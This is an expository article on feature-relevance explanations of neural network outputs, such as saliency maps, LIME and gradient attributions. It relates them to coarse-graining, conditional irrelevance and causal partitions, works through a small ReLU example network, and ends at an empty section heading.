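# Coarse-graining and feature-relevance explanations of neural network outputs

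## What a feature-relevance explanation says

A feature-relevance explanation explains why a neural network produced a particular output from a particular input by identifying which parts of the input mattered. It usually takes the form of a heatmap laid over a photograph, or a number beside each word or phrase in a sentence. Such explanations belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems intelligible to the people who build, check or rely on them. They are appealing because they leave out most of the detail in the input. Even a small photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but a heatmap lets the viewer focus on a few regions and ignore the rest. Scientists call this kind of description a coarse-graining because it groups together inputs that differ in detail. Whether the viewer is right to ignore the rest depends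 on the network and, less obviously, on how "mattered" is defined.

### A network as a function

To explain an output, one can treat the network as a function that takes a list of numbers, the input vector x = (x1, …, xd), and returns one or more scores. Each number is called an input component. A grey-scale photograph has one component per pixel, and a colour photograph has three per pixel. Text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network first converts each token into a vector of numbers.

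Explaining a network's output requires first choosing which number to explain. An image classifier returns one score for each class, such as "wolf" or "husky", and a last step usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "wolf" can therefore rise merely because the score for "husky" has dropped. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the unconverted scores to generate images typical of a class. Language models offer more choices because they produce many tokens, each with its own probability. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends an open-source library from Meta to such models. By default, the library explains the log probability of a chosen piece of output text, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Below, f(x) stands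 for the single score being explained.

Many networks are built from units that multiply each number they receive by a weight, add up the products and a constant, and apply the rectified linear function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. When many such units feed into one another, the score f(x) is linear within each small region of inputs, but its slopes change at the borders between regions. The gradient lists these slopes at a given input, one for each component. The entry for xi is the rate at which f(x) changes when xi alone changes slightly.

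If the score were linear throughout, w1x1 + … + wdxd + b, its gradient would be the same list of weights at every input, and that list would describe the whole function. No single list describes a ReLU network, so explaining one of its outputs is a different task from explaining the network. Simonyan and colleagues attempted both. They explained a class as a whole by computing an artificial image that made the class score as high as possible, with a penalty on large pixel values. They explained the score of a single photograph with a saliency map, a heatmap of how much each pixel influenced that score.

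Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, draw a matching distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. They also warn that features that are important overall may be unimportant for a given input, and vice versa. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the held-out test messages. The explanation for one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. This cast doubt on that one prediction. To judge the classifier as a whole, they also had to examine the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages and 99% of those came from the atheism group, and test the classifier on religious and atheist websites, where its accuracy fell to 57.3%. Feature-relevance explanations, as the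 term is used here, concern a single output.

### One image and one sentence

For their best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked twenty training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On sixty further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It therefore classified a husky in snow as a wolf. To explain that prediction, their method divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and picks out the patches that count most towards "wolf", which in this case show snow.

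Twenty-seven graduate students with some training in machine learning judged the classifier before and after they saw such explanations. The number who trusted it fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as something it might be using rose from twelve to twenty-five.

The sentence comes from Miglani and colleagues, who gave a language model the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include" and asked what bore on the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." They scored five parts of the prompt against each of the three hobbies:

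| Part of the prompt | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.466 | −0.264 | −0.452 |
| Palm Coast | 1.081 | −0.876 | −0.270 |
| FL | 0.607 | −0.362 | −0.351 |
| lawyer | 0.758 | −0.197 | 0.033 |
| His | 0.222 | −0.065 | −0.258 |

Each column is an attribution, which assigns one number to each feature. A feature can be any function of the input that we can call relevant in an explanation, such as a pixel, a patch, a word or the name of a city. A positive number means that the feature raised the score relative to some alternative, and a negative number means that the feature lowered it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a vector of contributions relative to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features. In Dave's example, the comparison is with other names, cities and jobs that could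 have appeared in the same places.

Miglani and colleagues describe the figures as effects on the probability of each hobby. But a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the 1.081 for "Palm Coast" is more likely a difference in log probability. On that reading, the city made golf about three times as probable as the alternatives would have. Miglani and colleagues also note that "Dave" and "His" count towards golf and against cooking, which may reflect a bias the model has learned. Each attribution applies to only one output. "Palm Coast", for example, has the largest figure for golf and the most negative one for hiking.

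### Two claims in every heatmap

Anyone who offers a heatmap as an explanation claims that the marked part of the input mattered to the output (relevance) and that the unmarked part did not (irrelevance). Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heatmaps this way. They point out that researchers test the first claim by erasing the marked part to see whether the output changes, and the second by erasing the unmarked part to see whether the output stays the same.

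A feature-relevance explanation implies that the marked features mattered and that the rest did not, and neither claim follows from the other. If a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" because of both snow and pointed ears, a heatmap that marks only the snow correctly implies that the snow mattered but wrongly implies that the ears did not. A heatmap that marks the entire photograph makes no false claim of irrelevance, but nobody learns anything from it. The claim of irrelevance makes the explanation useful, but it is also the riskier of the two because it usually covers far more of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues computed attributions for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The attributions concentrated on a few pixels that seem to be lesions. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that specialists might use such a picture to decide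 borderline grades, but a specialist who did so would be trusting that the rest of the retina played no part in the network's grade.

Good evidence supports both claims about the husky, though none of it comes from the heatmap. In the sixty further photographs, the presence of snow went with the answer "wolf", which supports the claim of relevance, and differences between the animals did not affect the answer, which supports the claim of irrelevance.

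The Palm Coast table is harder to read in this way, because a part of the prompt can be unmarked for two reasons. "His" has a small figure for hiking, which means it was only slightly relevant. The words "personal interests include" have no figure because their relevance was not measured. They belong to a template that stayed fixed while the five features varied, yet the model very probably would not have listed hobbies without them.

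Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that giving each part of the input its own relevance assumes that the parts contribute independently of one another. They do not endorse this assumption. If a network responds to "not" and "good" only in combination, there may be no fact about how much each word contributed separately.

The biggest gap, though, is that neither claim is definite until someone defines "mattered". It could mean that slightly changing the marked part would have changed the score, that removing it would have done so, that it accounts for some share of the score, or that it was enough by itself to secure the output whatever the rest had been. These readings are not equivalent, but people easily confuse them.

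### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if its claims about the network match what the network does, and plausible if it matches what people expect to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They concede that a network's reasoning process has no standard definition, which is a reason to define faithfulness by what the network does.

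In the husky example, an explanation that marks the snow is faithful, but rather implausible to someone who expects an animal classifier to rely on the animal. Marking the muzzle and ears would have been plausible but unfaithful. It would also have done more harm, because it would have reassured people about a classifier that deserved no trust. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to reflect how the model reached it. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

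An explanation can help people without being faithful, so its helpfulness doesn't establish its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though the marks are unrelated by design to how the model reached its answers. Similarly, the twenty-seven students' change of mind shows only that the explanations were useful. We know the explanations were also faithful from how the classifier was built and how it behaved on other photographs.

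For similar reasons, they want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people even when it is unfaithful or the model was wrong.

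Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be strictly faithful. They argue that an explanation loses information because it approximates the process it describes, so the explanation and the process must diverge at some inputs. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and in which regions of the input space.

### From image heatmaps to language models

The modern history begins with image classifiers. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient of a class score into a heatmap, an idea already used on simpler classifiers. That same year Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image to see which ones the classification depended on. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which explains any classifier by fitting a simple model to its behaviour near one input. By 2017 researchers were also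 dividing the score itself among the features, some of them using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Miglani and colleagues applied several of these methods to language model prompts in 2023. *JoPA* (2024) searches for parts of a prompt that jointly determine the generated text, since scoring parts one at a time may miss their combined effect.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field from a literature search that ended in April 2025, and calls attribution one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. According to the survey, attribution is best established among people who model tabular data, as in credit scoring. There the columns may hold a customer's age and account balance, and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, divides the prediction among them. Users of image classifiers see attributions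 as heatmaps. Developers of text classifiers use attributions to check whether a model relies on a shortcut, and some researchers use them during training to penalise a network for relying on features that people have labelled irrelevant. Applied papers report attributions as findings, and Sarpong and Commey complain that some treat them as causal effects in the world, which no standard method supports without further assumptions.

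It is less clear how much all these users gain, because evaluations with domain experts on real tasks remain rare. According to the survey, attribution for large language models is largely an open problem. The same prompt can yield different texts, gradients take a lot of computation at that scale, and researchers have not settled whether to score tokens, phrases or documents.

### The example network

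A very small network is enough to compare the different meanings of "mattered". It has three inputs and a single ReLU unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The third input, x3, does not appear in the formula, and the network ignores it. The output to explain is the one at x = (1, 1, 0). There the unit receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and passes on 0, so f = 1. When the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the network computes "x1 or x2":

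| x1 | x2 | 1 − x1 − x2 | After ReLU | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row holds whether x3 is 0 or 1. For inputs in between, f equals x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a two-input network of this kind to illustrate saturation, where a signal has reached its ceiling. Sundararajan and colleagues used a one-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

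Different definitions of relevance will give different answers about this network at (1, 1, 0). The whole function fits on one line, so we know what the network computes, and the disagreement must come from the definitions.

The input x3 also bears on Jacovi and Goldberg's doubt about strict faithfulness. An explanation of f that omits x3 loses information about the input but gets nothing wrong about the output, because no value of x3 could have changed the output. So their argument from lost information has force only where the omitted detail could have made a difference.

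## Coarse-graining: when detail counts as irrelevant

Detail in real networks is rarely as easy to dismiss as x3 in the example network. A classifier that relies on snow still receives the brightness of every pixel in the photograph, and small changes to many of those pixels would shift its score slightly. It helps to define exactly what omitting detail means before asking which detail an explanation can safely omit.

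### Sorting inputs into cells

A coarse-graining is a partition of the input space, the set of all inputs the network could receive. It puts each input in exactly one cell and describes the input only by that cell. For example, it could divide all photographs into those with snow at the bottom and those without. Any list of features also produces a partition, in which two inputs share a cell if they have the same value for every feature. Merging cells makes a partition coarser, and splitting them makes it finer.

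A cell is exact if every input in it gets the same score. When its inputs can only be 0 or 1, the example network has eight possible inputs, which we can sort in several ways:

| What the description keeps | Cells | Which cells are exact |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 and x3 | eight cells of one input | all |
| x1 and x2 | four cells of two inputs | all |
| whether "x1 or x2" holds | one cell of six inputs, one of two | both |
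| x1 | two cells of four inputs | only x1 = 1 |
| nothing | one cell of eight inputs | none |

Explaining the output at (1, 1, 0) requires only the cell containing that input to be exact. Keeping x1 alone is enough, because all four inputs with x1 = 1 score 1, even though scores vary among the inputs with x1 = 0. A weaker condition, which leads to δ-relevant sets, requires only that a large enough share of the inputs in the cell have the same output as the input being explained.

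Exact cells are of little use when scores vary continuously, because two photographs almost never get exactly the same score. A cell is approximate, within a tolerance ε, if no two inputs in it differ in score by more than ε. Suppose the inputs of the example network can take any value from 0 to 1. In the cell where x1 is at least 0.9, the score lies between 0.9 and 1 whatever x2 and x3 are, so the cell is approximate within 0.1.

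That figure follows from the formula, so it holds for every input in the cell. With a large network, a researcher would more likely try a few hundred inputs from a cell and record the largest difference in score. This is weaker evidence than a proved bound, because another input in the same cell could still score very differently. Nobody can check every possible input, since even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2^784 forms, or about 10^236.

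A proof of this kind must specify the range of the ignored inputs and bound their combined effect. Suppose x3 had a small weight in the example network, so that f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − 0.01x3). The output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so moving x3 from 0 to 1 changes the score by at most 0.01. If x3 could reach 100, however, it could change the score by 1. Similarly, a thousand inputs with a weight of 0.01 each, all negligible individually, could together shift the unit's total by 10, which is more than enough to move the score from 0 to 1.

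### The network's grouping and the explainer's

Networks coarse-grain their inputs too. The unit in the original example network outputs 0 for (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so nothing computed from its output can depend on which of the three the network received. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, call this kind of coarse-graining implicit because it arises from the network's own training and operation. They call coarse-graining explicit when a researcher imposes it afterwards to interpret the network.

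An explicit coarse-graining can group inputs that the implicit one separates. An explainer who keeps only x1 puts (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in the same cell, although the network gives them different scores. Resolution also affects which features are found. Greenspan and colleagues mention tools that extract features from a network's internal activity and find a single "scientist" feature at a coarse setting, but separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer at a finer one. They argue that the finest detail in an explanation should match the finest detail the network has learned to use, although an explainer may then choose a coarser description.

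Detail that is irrelevant to the network may still be relevant to the task. The wolf classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues grouped huskies in snow with wolves. An explanation that groups them the same way is faithful to the classifier, even though the classifier is bad. Other networks ignore changes that should alter the answer, a fault known as excessive invariance.

A model can also do better without detail that carries real information. In *Data coarse graining can improve model performance*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) analysed the effect of discarding features before training a linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. With 900 features, 1,200 training examples and a signal four times as strong as the noise, their formula gives an expected squared error of 3 times the noise variance. Discarding the weaker half of the features cuts the error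 to 1.4 times the noise variance, and discarding the stronger half raises it to 6.2 times. The weaker features did help to determine the answer, but the model had too few examples to learn their weights well. Calling a feature irrelevant can therefore mean that it is irrelevant to the right answer, to learning that answer, or to what the trained network does, and an explanation of an output needs the last meaning.

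### Conditional irrelevance

The network's score does not depend on x3. x1 and x2 can each change the score, but only by changing whether at least one of them is 1. The philosopher James Woodward calls this relation between fine detail and a coarse variable conditional irrelevance. He introduced the notion in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) to explain how theories of large-scale behaviour can work without information about the underlying parts. He sets it out more fully in *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), a draft commentary on a book by the philosopher of physics Robert Batterman.

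Take an outcome E, some coarse variables U and some fine variables L. The fine variables are irrelevant to E, conditional on the coarse ones, if three things are true:

1. Some change in L would change E.
2. Some change in U would change E.
3. With U held at its actual values, no change in L that is compatible with those values would change E.

The changes in this definition are interventions, meaning that someone alters a variable directly and observes the effect, rather than noting which values tend to occur together.

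Woodward's example is the flow of a fluid. The molecules matter to the flow, since a fluid with very different forces between its molecules would not obey the same equations. But once the fluid's pressure, density and velocity are fixed, further differences among the molecules have no effect on much of its large-scale behaviour. He stresses that this irrelevance is a matter of degree. The equations of flow still need a value for viscosity, which depends on the molecules. Whether the molecular details are irrelevant also depends on what we want to explain. The classical theory of dilute gases explains a good deal without quantum mechanics, but it fails for specific heats, the amounts of heat needed to warm the gas.

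To apply the definition to the example network with inputs of 0 or 1, let E be the score, let L be x1 and x2, and let U be whether "x1 or x2" holds. At (1, 0, 0), changing x1 to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, so x1 can make a difference, and by symmetry so can x2. Changing U from true to false also lowers the score. If we hold U true, x1 and x2 can be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), and the score is 1 in all three cases. If we hold U false, both must be 0. So x1 and x2 are irrelevant given "x1 or x2". The third input never makes a difference, so it fails condition 1 and is irrelevant outright.

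An explanation can therefore omit x3 entirely, but it can omit the separate values of x1 and x2 only if it gives the value of "x1 or x2" instead. Simply saying that x1 does not matter would be wrong for the input (1, 0, 0), where the score depends on x1.

Condition 3 holds for every value of U exactly when every cell of the partition by U is exact, so conditional irrelevance and exact cells are closely related. Woodward's version also requires interventions, which matters whenever the thing to be explained has causes outside the input.

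### Predicting an outcome and changing it

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) define two partitions of the same set of images to distinguish prediction from intervention. Both concern a behaviour T that follows an image, such as a person's answer or the firing of a neuron. The observational partition groups two images if T is equally probable given either image as it occurs in the world. The causal partition groups them if T would be equally probable after an experimenter replaced the current image with either one and changed nothing else.

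In their running example, two hidden coins determine what an image contains. If coin H1 comes up heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and H1 also makes T more likely, but not through the image. If coin H2 comes up heads, the image contains a horizontal bar, and seeing that bar makes T more likely. The vertical bar therefore predicts T without causing it, as a barometer predicts the weather, so drawing one into the image has no effect on T.

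Suppose T has a baseline probability of 0.1, a horizontal bar adds 0.5, and H1 adds 0.3. When an experimenter chooses the image, H1 still occurs half the time whatever the image contains, so it adds 0.15 on average.

| Image contains | Probability of T when the image occurs naturally | Probability of T when an experimenter supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| no bar | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
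| horizontal bar only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| both bars | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The observational partition has four cells, which merge in pairs to form the two cells of the causal partition. This fits the Causal Coarsening Theorem, according to which almost all probability distributions of this general form that produce a given observational partition also produce a causal partition that is the same or coarser. A researcher who already knows the observational cells therefore needs to test only one image from each, which saves a great deal of experimental work.

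The theorem doesn't show which observational cells to merge, so the experiments are still necessary. It also has exceptions. Suppose the horizontal bar and H1 each add 0.4 to the probability. An image with only a vertical bar and an image with only a horizontal bar are then both associated with a probability of 0.5, so they share an observational cell. But supplying these images in an experiment gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, respectively. Chalupka and colleagues construct other exceptions, including one in which neither partition is a coarsening of the other.

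Such cases require an exact balance, so they take up no volume in the space of possible probabilities, which is what "almost all" means here. The theorem covers only exact cells, not approximate ones. If the two effects were 0.40 and 0.41, the theorem would apply, but a researcher with a few hundred observations could not distinguish the effects and would probably group the two kinds of image together.

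It also does not guarantee that the causal partition contains only causal information. Chalupka and colleagues describe an image that is either all black or all white, with a hidden variable that influences both the image and T. The observational and causal partitions can then have the same two cells, but the probability of T when a black image is observed still differs from its probability when someone intervenes to make the image black.

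They tested their approach on computer-generated images with bars. Using the theorem, they assigned causal labels to naturally occurring images, trained a small network on them, and used it to try to alter images just enough to change T. Almost 40% of the first alterations failed, so correct labels for naturally occurring images had not been enough to teach the network which alterations would change T. After twenty rounds of checking the altered images and retraining the network on the results, about 6% failed, and the alterations added or removed horizontal bars but left vertical ones unchanged.

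Much of this difficulty disappears when the behaviour to be explained is a network's own output. The score depends only on the input and the network's fixed weights, so no hidden variable can influence it by another route. A given photograph gets the same score whether it came from a camera or an image editor. The observational and causal partitions therefore coincide, and the theorem is not needed. Researchers can also query a network as often as their computing resources allow, which is not true of a person or a neuron.

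But this holds only for whole inputs, not for the features within them. In a collection of photographs, snow may appear together with pale light, bare trees and a low sun, and a researcher cannot tell from the network's outputs on those photographs which of these it relies on. To find out, the researcher has to change the snow and keep the rest fixed. Chalupka and colleagues define an intervention on a feature in much this way, but they admit that it can be impossible because features may share pixels, as a picture's overall brightness and the shapes in it do. So with networks, the problem shifts from hidden causes to constructing suitable altered inputs.

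### Statistical relevance

The observational partition resembles an idea from the 1970s, when the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed explaining an event statistically by dividing the class of cases it belongs to into homogeneous cells. A cell is homogeneous if no further relevant division would split it into parts in which the event has different probabilities.

Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, proved that Salmon's homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. A statistic, or summary of data, is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about the quantity of interest, and minimal if it keeps as little else as possible. For the score of the example network with inputs of 0 or 1, the pair (x1, x2) is sufficient but not minimal, because it distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1), which have the same score. The value of "x1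 or x2" is both sufficient and minimal.

Räz links this result to neural networks through the information bottleneck, a method for compressing an input while preserving information about something else, such as its correct label. The method generalises minimal sufficient statistics, the ideal case, by trading compression against lost information. According to one theory of deep learning, training a network implicitly solves this problem. If so, a trained network would sort its inputs into roughly homogeneous cells. The equivalence between partitions and statistics is a theorem, but the link to real networks depends on this theory of training being correct.

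Räz calls the resulting kind of explanation "subcausal". The bars show why "causal" needs qualifying. Salmon's criterion would count the vertical bar as relevant to T because its presence changes the probability of T, even though drawing one in would change nothing.

### Relevant and irrelevant directions

All these definitions let us check whether a proposed coarse variable captures what matters, but they don't help us find one. Woodward concedes this about conditional irrelevance. He contrasts it with renormalisation, a set of techniques physicists use to find the right coarse variables for certain problems. He also leaves open whether his definition captures what physicists mean by relevance.

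Renormalisation starts from a detailed description of a system, such as a grid of tiny magnets, together with numbers called couplings that set how strongly the parts interact. A physicist might replace each block of neighbouring magnets with one average magnet and adjust the couplings so that the new description still predicts the correct large-scale measurements. Each repetition of this step gives a coarser description. A direction in the space of couplings is relevant if differences along it grow with repetition, irrelevant if they shrink, and marginal if they stay about the same. After ten steps, a difference that halves each time is less than a thousandth of its original size, while one that doubles is over a thousand times larger. Two materials that differ only in irrelevant directions therefore behave alike on a large scale.

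Greenspan and colleagues want to develop similar methods for neural networks. One candidate ranks patterns in the network by how much of the variation they account for, keeps the top ones and treats the long tail as irrelevant. The crucial property, which they call separation of scales, is that changes confined to the irrelevant directions should not move a chosen measurement by more than ε when the coarse description is held fixed.

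This amounts to Woodward's third condition, but it allows a tolerance and requires a proof. It also covers all the irrelevant directions jointly, which is necessary in cases like the thousand inputs with tiny weights. Greenspan and colleagues want the guarantee to extend to rare and possibly catastrophic changes, for which tests on typical inputs are little help. They think a probabilistic bound is a reasonable goal, but a strict one would be better.

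A ranking by variation cannot provide the guarantee by itself. Suppose x3 had a weight of 5 but were 0 in nearly every input the example network received. It would account for almost none of the variation, so the ranking would put it at the bottom. But a single unusual input with x3 = 1 could change the score from 0 to 1.

For now, separation of scales in neural networks is a research proposal. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that modern networks can be renormalised in the strict sense, and they expect rigorous results to come first from toy models and under restricted conditions. One obstacle is that networks lack a natural measure of scale, such as distance or energy in physical systems. The proposal specifies the kind of bound that would justify ignoring detail, which is more than most explanation methods offer, but no such bound has yet been established for heatmaps.

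### Explanations that are too coarse

Some philosophers argue that when an explanation may omit a detail, omitting it makes the explanation better. Their criterion is proportionality, which requires a cause to be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. In a standard example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "The target was red" seems a better explanation than "the target was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too. In his earlier work, Woodward expressed proportionality as a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect.

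Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this criterion is either too weak to choose between explanations or strong enough to choose absurd ones. For example, a variable could have just two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the match is one-to-one, as it is for red and non-red, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer red.

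The obvious repair, requiring the variable to cover every way the pigeon might come to peck, favors explanations that are too broad. Red then beats scarlet, but "red, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or electrical stimulation of the cerebellum" beats red. Also preferring causes that work under a wide range of background conditions would count against the long list, because each item on it needs its own conditions. But Franklin-Hall answers that we can write those conditions into the list. The winning explanation is then that the pigeon was in one of the complete circumstances in which it would peck, which is true and fully general but explains almost nothing.

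The objection applies almost unchanged to neural networks. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog", and someone explains this by saying that the photograph is among the inputs the network labels "dog". The corresponding partition has two cells, the inputs that get the label and those that do not. Both cells are exact with respect to the label, and no coarser partition has exact cells unless the label never varies. Given the cell, every pixel is conditionally irrelevant. The cell is also a minimal sufficient statistic for the label. The explanation therefore passes every test in this section, even though it only repeats the output.

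Woodward replied to his critics by reformulating proportionality and giving conditional irrelevance a central role. According to the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, he no longer penalises a cause for having several values that lead to the same effect, and he holds that proportionality permits coarse variables without requiring them. The criterion therefore no longer favours vacuous explanations. But it doesn't count against the finest detail either, so an explanation in terms of fundamental physics could satisfy it best. Woodward responds that nobody ever has such an explanation, because we never know the exact physical state of a system such as a pigeon.

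One defence of coarse explanations rests partly on our ignorance. It is weaker for neural networks, because anyone with full access to a network can list every pixel value and every weight, and so already has the finest-grained account of the output. But people cannot take in that much detail, so the case for coarse explanations of networks must rest on the limits of human understanding.

Those limits also suggest an answer to the charge of vacuity. Franklin-Hall concludes that we need to restrict which variables an explanation may use, and one option she considers is to favour variables that people can manipulate. For networks, we could require features that a person can recognise or change in an input without first running the network. This would allow snow as a feature but exclude "an input the network classifies as a dog".

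The test applies to descriptions of cells, not to the cells themselves. With inputs of 0 or 1, "x1 or x2" picks out the same six inputs of the example network as "the score is 1", so the two partitions are identical. Only the first description is informative, because it lets us work out the score from the input. Heatmaps avoid vacuity because they refer only to parts of the input, but this limits what they can express. A heatmap can mark x1, x2 or both, but it cannot express "at least one of them".

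## Relevance as local sensitivity

A heatmap needs one number for each input component, and the gradient supplies these numbers cheaply. Under this definition, the relevance of xi to the score at an input x is the partial derivative:

∂f/∂xi = the limit, as h approaches 0, of [f(x1, …, xi + h, …, xd) − f(x)] / h

The derivative is the rate at which the score changes when xi alone changes by an infinitesimal amount from its value in the given input. If the derivative is 3, raising xi by 0.001 raises the score by about 0.003. Raising xi by 1 may not raise the score by 3, because the slope may change along the way.

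The derivative also depends on the input's units. If a credit model's score rises by 0.02 for each extra thousand pounds of income, the derivative is 0.02 with income in thousands of pounds and 0.00002 with income in pounds. This matters little for pixels, which share a scale, but it makes raw derivatives a poor way to compare the relevance of columns in a table.

### Why the gradient can jump

A network with one layer of ReLU units computes

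f(x) = c + Σj vj ReLU(wj · x + bj)

where wj and bj are the input weights and constant of unit j, and vj is the weight on its output. A unit is active if its total is positive and inactive otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the active units contribute linear terms and the inactive ones contribute nothing, so the gradient is the sum of vjwj over the active units. The same reasoning covers deeper networks, because a chain of linear steps is itself linear. This is why ReLU networks are piecewise linear, with one set of slopes for each pattern of active and inactive units.

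When an input crosses the border where unit j switches on or off, the score changes continuously because the unit's output is 0 at the border, but the gradient abruptly gains or loses the term vjwj. In the example network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the input (0.49, 0.5, 0) has score 0.99 and gradient (1, 1, 0), while (0.51, 0.5, 0) has score 1 and gradient (0, 0, 0).

The input (1, 0, 0) lies on the border. Lowering x1 from there reduces the score at a rate of 1, while raising it has no effect, so the derivative does not exist. Software usually returns 0 for it, which gives x1 no relevance even though changing x1 from 1 to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

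In large networks such jumps can occur between images that look the same. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with random noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but its derivatives with respect to the pixel they tracked fluctuated sharply.

### Gradient saliency

Simonyan and colleagues justified their saliency maps by approximating the score near a photograph x⁰ with a linear function:

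f(x) ≈ f(x⁰) + Σi wi (xi − x⁰i), where wi = ∂f/∂xi at x⁰

To make a map, they computed the gradient of the class score with a single pass of backpropagation. This pass works backwards from the score one layer at a time and multiplies the signal at each ReLU by 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. They then took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

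They expected the pixels with the steepest slopes to coincide with the object, and tested this in a 2013 competition to locate objects in photographs. Their method, which also spread the marked area to pixels of similar colour, missed the object in 46.4% of test images with five guesses allowed. The winner, which had learned from images with the objects' positions marked, missed in 29.9%. The maps therefore contained information about where objects were, although the network had learned only from class labels.

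The absolute value of a pixel's slope doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov and colleagues found that using absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. They suggested that, in a classifier that recognises balls, the slopes may be negative for a dark ball on a light background and positive for a light ball on a dark one. For white digits on black, the sign is informative and worth keeping.

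### Saturation

At (1, 1, 0), the example network's unit receives −1 and is inactive, so all three derivatives are 0. These values are correct for infinitesimal changes. The score stays at 1 until x1 and x2 have fallen by a total of 1.

The gradient is a badly incomplete account of what mattered. It is zero for x1 and x2, just as it is for x3, which the network ignores. This problem is called saturation, and it arises because a feature can have a large effect over a wide range but a slope of zero at the input being explained. Saturation also affects the claim of irrelevance behind every heatmap. The flat region around (1, 1, 0) is an exact cell, so ignoring detail within it is safe. But the gradient does not show how far the region extends, and reading a zero as "this input does not matter" assumes that it extends everywhere.

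### Gradient times input

An early modification multiplies each derivative by the component's value, giving xi · ∂f/∂xi. For a linear score w1x1 + … + wdxd, these products are the terms of the sum, so they add up to the score. They also do not depend on the units, because changing from pounds to thousands of pounds divides xi by 1,000 and multiplies the derivative by 1,000. At (0.3, 0.3, 0), the example network's score is 0.6, and the method assigns 0.3 to x1, 0.3 to x2 and 0 to x3.

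At (1, 1, 0) the products are all 0, because multiplying a zero slope by any input gives zero. Shrikumar and colleagues likewise note that the method uses the sign and strength of the input but does not solve saturation. Multiplying by the input also creates a new problem, which Smilkov and colleagues describe. If 0 stands for black, the map will never mark a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. They add that the sharp edges in these maps may come from the photograph rather than from the network.

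*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that gradient times input gives the same result as layer-wise relevance propagation in piecewise-linear networks if the calculation includes the units' constants. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units below in proportion to what they contributed. Its usual variants divide the shares by other rules and can give different results.

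### Guided backpropagation

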